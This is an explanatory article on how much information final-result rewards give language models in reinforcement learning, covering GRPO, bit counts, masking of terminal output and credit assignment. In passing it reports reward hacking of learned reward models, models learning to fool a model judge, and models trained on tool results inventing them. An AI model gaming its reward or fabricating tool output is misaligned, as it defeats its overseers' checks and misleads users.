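# Low information per episode in outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning

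## How training on final results works, and the complaint against it

In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, a language model attempts a task and a program checks the final result. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed attempts less probable. The "reasoning" models that OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies have built depend heavily on this method. Critics, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Toby Ord, argue that checking the final result provides too little information per attempt, and that people learn more from each attempt because they review what went right and wrong. If the critics are right, it may take longer than many forecasters expect before an AI system can learn a job the way a new employee does.

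### Sampling, checking, shifting probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token fairly well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. When the text is a maths problem, the continuation is sometimes a correct solution, and reinforcement learning relies on these occasional successes.

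An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final result. Researchers also call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats an episode as a series of decisions, in which the model chooses each token given the question and everything written so far. A 5,000-token solution is 5,000 decisions. An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of the episode, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. When an automatic check computes the score, such as a match with a known answer or a unit test for code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

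*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one such training run. At each step, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced 16 episodes on each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A rule-based program checked final answers to maths problems against the known answers and ran code against test cases. Episodes also earned a reward for setting out the reasoning and answer in a prescribed format. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning, which could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 after step 8,200. DeepSeek used fixed rules because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the model being trained earns high scores in ways the designers did not intend. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million episodes, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

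The rule for turning scores into changes of the weights is much older. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a class of rules that he named REINFORCE, including a version for episodes with one reward at the end. Written for a language model, it is

Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change to them after one episode, x for the prompt, and yₜ for the token at position t. The expression π(…) is the probability that the model gave to that token at that point, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights that raises that probability. R is the reward, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The update adds up these directions over all the tokens of the episode and moves the weights along the sum in proportion to R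 − b, which is how much better the episode did than expected. If the episode did worse than expected, R − b is negative and the weights move the other way.

These methods are called policy gradient methods, and the quantity R − b, how much better an episode did than expected, is called its advantage. The advantage multiplies the whole sum, so every token in the episode has the same multiplier. Working out which steps caused the result is called the credit assignment problem, and REINFORCE does not address it within an episode. Williams proved that the average update lies in a direction in which expected reward rises, but the update from any single episode may be far from that average.

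Someone still has to supply the baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate at each token how well the episode is going. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model. It took a great deal of memory and computation, and they noted that a reward at the last token alone makes it hard to train such a model to be accurate at every token. Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. For a group of G episodes with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of episode i is

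Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of episode i gets the advantage Aᵢ. The weights then move as in REINFORCE, with Aᵢ in the place of R − b and an average over the group. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and the original version penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Because an advantage in GRPO is nothing more than an episode's standing among its peers, practitioners often sample far more attempts per question than with older methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question, with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens each. A year later DeepSeek used fewer episodes per question and let each run up to 64 times as long, still with one check of the answer at the end.

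### One problem, eight episodes

If a model runs eight episodes on one maths problem and two end in the right answer, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. This example omits division by the standard deviation for simplicity, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If a successful episode is 3,000 tokens long, all 3,000 tokens get +0.75, even if 800 of them went into a substitution that led nowhere before the model started afresh and found the answer. If a failed episode was sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line, its sound steps get −0.25, the same as the slip.

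The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update depends only on how the two successes differ from the six failures. If all eight episodes open with the same sentence, their effects on that sentence's probability cancel exactly, and they stop cancelling where the episodes diverge.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here, would make the advantages +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends omitting this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. GRPO also divides each episode's contribution by its length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. The corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In a test on a small model, its wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's.

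How much a group teaches depends on how evenly it splits. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the update on one question is always the same contrast, the average direction of the successes minus the average direction of the failures, multiplied by a number that depends only on the split. Without the division that number is k(G − k)/G² for k successes out of G. With it, the number is the square root of that. For groups of eight and no division:

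| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all the episodes in a group succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The chance of such a unanimous group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the number of episodes in the group and p is the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds at the task in one episode. For groups of eight, that is about 10% at a pass rate of 25% and about 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates.

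Engineers can partly work around this. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that keeps sampling questions, discarding those whose attempts all succeed or all fail, until the batch is full. When the team added this step to a run that already had its other improvements, the AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50. The discarded episodes still use computation, but with the filter the run reached the same performance sooner. A question the model never gets right still contributes nothing, even if the failed attempts contain good ideas.

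### Karpathy's complaint

Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, set out his objections in October 2025 in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had raised the subject by asking about a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded or failed. We say that she has gained wisdom and experience, but we don't think she gained them because the outcome raised or lowered the probability of each thing she did in those years. Something richer and more deliberate happened, and Patel asked what corresponds to it in machine learning.

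Karpathy answered that nothing does yet. He described a model making a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of which reach the answer in the back of the book. By the arithmetic above, without the division, each token in the three successful attempts gets +0.97 and each token in the other 97 gets −0.03. He raised his objections to this procedure together, but they are separate claims that need different kinds of evidence.

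He argued that an episode may represent a minute or more of work but yields only one number, which training then spreads over the entire episode. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". For a pass-or-fail check, that number carries at most one bit of information.

He also claimed that the reward credits steps that don't deserve it. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and the update reinforces them along with the steps that worked, as it did with the 800 wasted tokens in the example above. Karpathy called this noise, and specialists say that the estimator has high variance. The complaint is compatible with Williams's theorem, because the theorem is about the average over many episodes and the complaint is about what each episode contributes.

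His other two claims compare models with people. He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem. "Hundreds" is high for the DeepSeek runs described above, which sampled 16 or 64 attempts per question at a time, but the contrast with a person remains. Earlier in the interview, he went further and argued that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks such as problem-solving, and that what they do learn that way is closer to motor skill, like throwing a ball through a hoop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he predicts himself and other people better when he assumes they do use reinforcement learning.

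Karpathy's last claim answers Patel's question about the founder. He said that when people find a solution, they review which parts went well, which did not, and what to do differently next time. He saw no equivalent of this in the language models of the time, or of what he supposes happens in sleep, when the day's experience passes from something like a context window (the text a model is working from) into the brain. A model would need a phase in which it analyses at length what has happened, writes new training material about it, and distils the result back into its weights. He suggested that the updated weights might be a small add-on for each user, called a LoRA, with the main model left unchanged.

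Karpathy said that papers on reflection and review had begun to appear because the need for such methods was obvious to everyone in the field. He had not seen anyone show convincingly that such a method works in general at the scale of a leading laboratory, though he granted that these laboratories are fairly closed and might know more. When Patel asked why developers do not simply score every step, Karpathy replied that nobody has a reliable automatic way to give partial credit, and that when another model acts as judge, the model being trained learns to fool it.

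Karpathy also said that reinforcement learning is terrible but that "everything that we had before it is much worse". Before it, developers trained models to imitate solutions that people had written. With a reward, a model can improve on any problem that has a checkable answer without copying an expert's solution, and it can find solutions that no person would have thought of. In earlier posts on X, he had described himself as "bearish on reinforcement learning" but expected its use in training language models to keep growing substantially, as The Decoder reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. He wrote in those posts that people use better methods, which nobody has yet properly invented and scaled for models.

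The complaint matters to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, because much valuable work is more like a founder spending a decade building a company than like solving a maths problem. Results arrive late, the situation does not repeat, and no program can check the results. If a model can acquire a lasting skill only through many attempts and an automatic check, each such job needs either a purpose-built training environment or a new way of learning. Karpathy says AI agents cannot yet replace an employee or an intern, partly because they do not retain what they are told, and he expects the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. Mowshowitz accepts much of this description but rejects the forecast. Building something on the principles of human review seems "super doable" to him,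 and a decade seems "like an eternity". Someone could also think the method wasteful and still expect it to lead to AGI, if developers can pay for enough episodes. The complaint supports long timelines only if the waste limits what models can learn and a replacement is far off.

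## How many bits a final result can carry

The claim that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit comes from information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

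The result of an episode is one of two messages. With probability p, the pass rate, it is a pass and supplies −log₂ p bits. Otherwise it is a fail and supplies −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average over both is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass/fail result peaks at one bit when the pass rate is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, where the result is certain. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure carries 0.014, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, so the average is only 0.08 bits.

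### Being told the answer

In an essay, Patel compared the information in a final result with the information in pretraining, where the text supplies the correct next token whatever the model would have guessed. To compare the two directly, he considered a task whose answer is a single token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then p is its pass rate, and seeing the correct token supplies −log₂ p bits.

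| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail result, average bits | Being told the right answer, bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | about 80 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 16.6 | about 90,000 |

The bottom row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Suppose the text is "The sky is" and the next word is "blue". In pretraining, a single example updates the weights to make "blue" more likely. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model samples words more or less at random and would need on the order of 100,000 samples before one passed.

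Some of Patel's readers found a flaw in the comparison. Above a pass rate of 50%, his formulas assign more information to a pass-or-fail result than to the correct answer, with 0.47 bits against 0.15 at 90%. That can't be right, because anyone who knows the correct answer can also work out whether a guess was correct. The 0.47 is an average over both possible results, while the 0.15 is the value of a single event. A fair comparison averages both. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and those probabilities are accurate, being told the right answer supplies 1.49 bits on average, while being told whether a sampled guess was right supplies 0.91.

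When a question has only two possible answers, a pass-or-fail mark conveys exactly what a label would, because "wrong" means that the other answer is right. Patel's formulas would still give 0.08 bits for the mark and 6.6 bits for the label if the model assigns the right answer a probability of 1%. The 0.08 is the information for an observer who already knows that the model fails 99 times in 100. Each failure supplies 6.6 bits, the same as the label, when measured against the model's own probabilities, which put 99% on the wrong answer.

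This objection is correct, but it barely weakens the argument about language models, because a failed proof or program rules out only one of an enormous number of possible attempts without revealing the right one. The bottom row of the table, where the model guesses at random among 100,000 tokens, holds under either way of counting.

### Bits per unit of computation

Patel's main interest was in how much a model can learn for a given amount of computation, which he split into two factors:

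bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A sample is one token in pretraining and one whole episode in reinforcement learning. Critics had already complained that reinforcement learning yields few samples per FLOP, since a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to complete one sample. Patel added that the number of bits per sample is usually low as well, and that the two factors multiply. An episode of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token at a pass rate of 50%, and about 0.000008 at a pass rate of 1%.

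Patel also argued that an ordinary graph of bits against pass rate makes reinforcement learning look better than it should. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, are power laws. Patel took this to mean that every tenfold rise in pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. He therefore plotted pass rate on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal amounts of computation. On that scale, reinforcement learning comes close to pretraining only in a narrow range at the right-hand end, where pass rates are highest.

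Readers objected to this step too. Scaling laws describe the error in predicting text, and where they extend to success on tasks, they fit the error rate better than the pass rate. Plotting error rates on a logarithmic scale would stretch the range of pass rates from 90% to 100% and compress everything below it. Patel's graph is therefore a poor guide to how much of a training run a model spends at each pass rate. Even so, results carry almost no information on tasks the model almost never completes.

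Developers mostly avoid very low pass rates by pretraining first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training run. At those pass rates, a result carries 0.62 and 0.76 bits respectively. The true averages are lower, because some problems are much easier or harder than the mean. Patel suggested that pretraining and longer reasoning help because they raise the pass rate, and that ordering tasks by difficulty helps because it keeps the pass rate in the useful range. Self-play, in which a system competes against a near-equal opponent, keeps the pass rate at about 50%.

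### Ord's estimate

Ord quantified the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, the most one token of pretraining text can supply. Once a model has learned how common each token is, this drops to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

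As a check, he assumed that GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weaker evidence than a measurement of what the weights hold, because it shows only that they have room for 3 bits per token.

Ord based the reinforcement learning estimate on DeepSeek-R1. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Each episode provides at most one bit and takes more than 10,000 tokens, so training provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure.

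The ratio of information to generated tokens is worse for agents that work on long tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's model o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. With that budget, o3 succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 generated a million of those tokens itself. Training on such tasks would then supply less than one bit per million generated tokens, and he estimated that pretraining supplies roughly a million times as much information per token. The ratio depends directly on his guess, but it gets worse as developers train on longer tasks, because a longer episode still ends in one result.

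A pass/fail result carries a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%. A developer trying to raise reliability above 99% gets 0.08 bits per episode, a difficulty that Ord mentions in a footnote.

Ord warned that these figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning, since a model might absorb very little of the information in pretraining text. But he calculated that for pretraining to teach less per token than the most that million-token episodes could teach, a model would have to retain less than one bit per million tokens of text. Over GPT-4's 10¹³ tokens, that is fewer than 10 million bits, or less than one bit for every 100,000 parameters. Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, about the size of two or three novels as plain text, and large models plainly retain more than that. There is little reason to doubt that pretraining teaches more per token than episodes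 this long, though the calculation doesn't establish the exact ratio.

Bits also differ in value. It takes many bits to specify the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and they help with almost nothing, while success or failure always bears on the task. Patel conceded this, and added that written instructions for a task seldom include the thinking someone uses to notice and correct a mistake, which a model can find for itself in reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count of bits but argues that a few are enough when all of them concern the right objective. Patel countered that a model gets these valuable bits only while its pass rate is neither very low nor very high.

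How much a few bits can teach a model depends on what they have to specify. Twenty bits can pick one option out of a million, which is a lot if the model can already produce all of them. But specifying a colleague's ten-digit telephone number takes 33 bits. The number of bits therefore limits how much new detail a model can learn from results alone, but it is a much weaker guide to how much results can improve the model's use of what it already knows.

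### Adding up a training run

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab, argues that supervised learning provides O(number of tokens) bits per episode, which grows in proportion to the episode's length, while policy gradient methods provide only O(1), which does not grow with length.

Schulman's team trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Schulman concluded that a LoRA, a small add-on to a model, can store everything such a run can teach, and his maths experiments supported this.

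When a model makes K attempts at one question, the results can carry up to K bits if each attempt can pass or fail regardless of the others, as when a checker runs eight different programs against hidden tests. The number of successes, which ranges from 0 to K, carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits, or 3.2 for a group of eight. But that number sets only the size of a GRPO update, and the direction depends on which attempts succeeded. With eight independent attempts and a known pass rate of 25%, the results carry 6.5 bits, of which 2.3 are in the number of successes and 4.2 are in which attempts succeeded. At a pass rate of 50%, the results carry the full eight bits.

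Maths problems with a single right answer have a lower ceiling. Attempts that reach the same final answer pass or fail together, and the answers are known before the check runs. If a group contains M different answers, the check can reveal only which of them is right or that none is. That makes M + 1 possibilities, so the group carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Since M is never larger than K, log₂(K + 1) is a valid ceiling for these problems. It cuts Schulman's 320,000 bits to about 50,000. If all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's questions had been of this kind, it would cut the 5.3 million to about 1.4 million. The reward for using the prescribed format could add a little, mainly early in the run, before the model used the format every time. These lower ceilings strengthen Schulman's conclusion.

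*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) reports another bound, which it attributes to the researcher Yingru Li. When one advantage applies to a whole episode, the update carries at most log₂(B) bits, where B is the batch size. This can't be a limit on the whole batch, because two attempts at unrelated questions, each with a 50% pass rate, carry two bits between them, while log₂(2) is one. The formula makes more sense as a limit on a single episode, because a batch of B episodes contains at most B different advantages, and picking out one of them takes at most log₂(B) bits. For pass-or-fail rewards, that adds nothing to the simpler limit of one bit per episode. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 episodes per step, the limit would be 9 bits if the formula covered the whole batch, but as many as 512 if each episode could carry one bit.

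A pass-or-fail result adds at most one bit of information to an update, even though the update is a list of billions of numbers. When a model works without tools, it writes the whole attempt before the check runs, drawing each token from its own probabilities. The text fixes the line along which the weights can move, and the result determines only how far they move and in which direction along that line. With a fixed baseline, there are two possible updates, one for a pass and one for a fail. Someone who had already read the attempt could learn from the update only whether the attempt passed. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which states that no calculation can add information about something beyond what its inputs contain.

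Lu reports that giving each token its own advantage raises Li's limit to H(r), the entropy of the rewards. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, that entropy is still at most one bit.

Scoring an episode as pass or fail limits the result to one bit, but developers can use a more detailed score where they have a better one. A score with m possible levels carries up to log₂ m bits. If a program faces ten tests, the number it passes carries up to 3.5 bits, and a list of which tests it passed carries up to 10. A right-or-wrong verdict on every token would carry up to one bit per token. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

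### The text that training leaves out

An agent also receives a great deal of information during an episode. For example, a coding agent runs a command and reads the resulting file listing or error message before writing the next command. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) relates an agent's data efficiency to what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. A language model retains the terminal's output in its context during the episode, but standard training does little to carry that output over into the weights.

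The reason is a convention called masking. Developers usually compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only over the tokens that the model itself wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls the rule non-negotiable for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. It warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. Terminal output, which masking would exclude, made up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 recorded terminal sessions used for training in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026).

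Masking doesn't keep all of this out of the weights. If an agent reads an error message, repeats its content in its own reasoning and then succeeds, training makes that reasoning more probable, including the content it repeated. The one-bit argument assumes that the model wrote its attempt without outside help, so for agents it limits only what the result adds, not everything in the update. In practice, the amount of outside information that gets in this way seems to be small. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that GRPO hardly changed how well models predicted terminal output, even when it improved their success on tasks.

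Shrivastava and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, then put the terminal output back into training. Their method, ECHO, keeps the GRPO update on the agent's own tokens and adds a small loss for errors in predicting what the terminal returned. It needs no extra episodes and learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones, which matters because often fewer than 15% of their 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded. For their 14-billion-parameter model, ECHO cut the prediction error on one set of tasks from 0.24 to 0.07 per token. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.24 is about 0.35 bits, so a thousand tokens of terminal output held about 350 bits that the model could not predict, compared with at most one bit in the final result.

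On the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2.0, the smaller model succeeded in 5.2% of single attempts with ECHO and 2.7% with GRPO alone. The larger model succeeded in 10.8% with ECHO and 5.2% with GRPO alone. The difference was negligible, at 7.9% against 7.6%, for a model that had first imitated about 15,000 expert attempts. The extra loss also needed a low weight, because at four times the chosen weight, training could collapse into episodes whose terminal output was easy to predict and useless.

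Zhang and colleagues removed the mask earlier, while the model was imitating recorded sessions, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% when trained with the mask. Their 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse without the mask on a single attempt (11.0% compared with 12.3%) but better with 16 attempts per task (27.0% compared with 23.6%). When they applied ECHO to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the mask, it solved 9.6% on a single attempt, fewer than with plain GRPO. The benefit of predicting terminal output thus varies with the starting model and the number of attempts allowed.

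Some of the extra information is not useful. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses a loss that puts less weight on the random strings, product names and identification numbers common in tool output, because no model can predict them and they teach it nothing about the effects of its actions.

A more serious doubt is whether the content of the output causes the gains at all. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the result of each action in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted actions, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. When they repeated the training with targets from unrelated moments in the simulation, the model became much worse at prediction, but its success rate still reached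 34.6%. With rewards decided by coin flips, it reached 30.4%. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, both controls led to higher success rates than training on the true outcomes.

Che and colleagues' controls show that an agent can improve after training on prediction without having learned much from the information in it, so a higher success rate is not enough to show that the extra bits caused the improvement. The study did not test ECHO, and its main experiments rewarded whole predictions, whereas ECHO trains on each token of the terminal's output.

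## How one result is credited to thousands of steps

The number of bits in a result limits how much a model can learn from it. Karpathy also complained to Patel that the update reinforces wrong turns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* that GRPO pushes decisive deductions and stylistic filler in the same direction. This is true of a single episode but not of the average over many episodes, because a step that has no effect on the result gets pushed down as much as up.

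### Why useless steps cancel out

At any point in an episode, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so training can't make one token likelier without making others less likely. If we average the directions ∇ log π over the tokens that the model might choose at that point, weighting each by its probability, they cancel:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

If the choice makes no difference to the result, the average advantage is the same whichever token the model picks. The expected update from that choice is then the average advantage times zero, which is zero. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to show that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token it is applied to.

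Suppose a model approaches a problem either by substitution, which succeeds 80% of the time, or by trying cases, which succeeds 20% of the time, and uses each method in half of its attempts. Half of its attempts also open with "Let's see" and half with "First", at random and with no effect on what follows. The overall pass rate of 50% is the baseline. The last column shows the typical error of each average after 32 attempts, with 16 attempts in each row.

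| Choice | Success rate | Expected advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 80% | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| Trying cases | 20% | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Let's see" | 50% | 0 | 0.125 |
| "First" | 50% | 0 | 0.125 |

The effect of the choice of method is three standard errors from zero, so it is easy to distinguish from noise. The opening phrase has no true advantage, but any one batch could easily give an estimate of 0.125 in either direction, and the update would then favour one phrase by luck. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the standard error.

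This cancellation holds for the plain policy gradient and for Dr. GRPO. GRPO divides by response length, so useless text in a wrong answer reduces the penalty per token, and training can reinforce such text on net.

It is harder to predict how training affects a wasteful detour that tends to accompany success, because the effect depends on why the two go together. Suppose the model sometimes begins with a careful plan, succeeds 70% of the time when it does, and follows a harmless dead end only after such plans. Against a baseline of 50%, the dead end has an average advantage of +0.2. But anything else the model might have written after the same plan also averages +0.2, so the expected push towards the dead end is zero.

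Suppose instead that hitting the dead end prompts the model to check its work, and that the check catches errors. Attempts with the detour then succeed more often because of it, so training will make the detour more common, and Karpathy's objection still holds after averaging over many attempts. The update compares the detour only with what the model currently does otherwise. If the model never tries a direct route followed by a check, the update can't favor that route over the detour. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward also doesn't penalize the wasted tokens.

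### Noise in long episodes

Averaging requires enough attempts, and longer episodes require more. In the example, the update changes the model's preference between two options in proportion to the difference in their success rates. The true difference is 0.6 for the two methods and zero for the two opening phrases. After 32 attempts, the estimated difference for the opening phrases has a standard error of 0.18, which is small compared with 0.6.

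Suppose each episode contains 3,000 such choices, none of which affects the outcome. If each choice has its own direction in the space of weights, the accidental changes add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number. Their combined size is 0.18 × √3,000, or about 9.7, which is 16 times the useful change. The accidental and useful changes become equal in size only after about 8,300 attempts.

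The useful change still accumulates from one update to the next, while the accidental ones partly cancel. But in a real model the choices share weights, so accidental changes also disturb other behaviour, and developers have to keep each update small. Learning through many small updates favours lessons that recur over decisions that come up once, such as a founder's choice of first market. Checking the last line of a solution helps on thousands of questions, and a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 512 episodes per step, gets through 8,300 attempts in about 16 steps.

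The figure of 16 is too high, because most tokens are far more predictable than a coin flip and so add little noise. Li, Xu and colleagues estimate a token's contribution as 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where π is the model's probability for each token, y is the token chosen, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. On average this is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 when the model is 99% sure of one of them. If all 3,000 filler tokens were that predictable, the noise would be about three times the useful change.

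They blame this noise for a common failure in which a model improves for hundreds of steps and then collapses as its updates suddenly grow. To reduce it, they compute a separate baseline at each token position by averaging the group's results, with more weight on the attempts that have accumulated the most noise by that position. With this baseline, groups of 4 attempts performed about as well as groups of 32, and training used about two thirds fewer tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 25.3% under GRPO. The method adds no information about which step was right, so these gains suggest that noise had kept training from using much of the information already in the results.

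Studies disagree about how well length alone predicts the noise. *VL Norm* (2025) compares the gradients of individual responses with the average of 128 and finds that the variance grows in proportion to length. Li, Xu and colleagues find that responses of the same length differ widely in noise, and that among attempts at one question the longer ones tend to be less noisy. When they weighted attempts by length instead of by their own measure, training collapsed early. *VL Norm* measured actual gradients from the model's last layer, while Li, Xu and colleagues used their probability-based estimate. Noise can grow with length over a whole training run even if length is a poor way to tell which of eight attempts is the noisy one.

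### Crediting a step before the result is in

Reinforcement learning had ways of giving steps different amounts of credit long before language models. The simplest is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between the action and the reward. It suits tasks where recent actions matter most. In a long solution, the decisive step may come early, and with γ = 0.999 a reward that arrives 3,000 tokens later counts for only 5% of its value. Developers of reasoning models therefore often set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

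A value function is more selective. It estimates the expected reward from the present position, V(s), which for a pass-or-fail task is the probability of success given everything written so far. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward received at step t, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the positions before and after it. In the example, V starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 when the model chooses substitution, so that choice immediately gets +0.3. The filler that follows leaves V at 0.8 and gets zero. If the model then makes a sign error that lowers V to 0.05, the error gets −0.75, and the failure at the end adds the last −0.05. These changes add up to −0.5, the advantage that a plain average baseline would have given every token, whether sound or not.

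The agent has to learn V from experience. It can wait for the result and then move its earlier estimates towards that result. In temporal-difference learning, it instead moves V(sₜ) towards rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. If a chess program has already learned that being a rook ahead usually wins, it can learn that a certain manoeuvre is good as soon as the manoeuvre wins a rook, without finishing the game.

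The estimates may be wrong, so PPO, the method that GRPO replaced, usually blends the two approaches:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, a step's credit is only the immediate change in the estimate V, which has little noise but carries over any error in V. With γ and λ both at 1, the credit is the final result minus V(sₜ), which is noisier but right on average even if V is wrong.

A learned world model goes further by predicting what each action will lead to. An agent can use it to compare actions without carrying them out, including actions it has never tried. A maths problem solved purely in text gives a world model nothing to learn, since each new state is just the previous text plus one token. A world model is useful where something outside the agent responds, such as a terminal or a customer.

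### Sutton's reply

In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel asked Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, how an AI could reward itself for progress long before the final result, as people do. Sutton replied that "this is something we know very well". A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who makes progress thinks success is more likely, "and that rewards the steps along the way".

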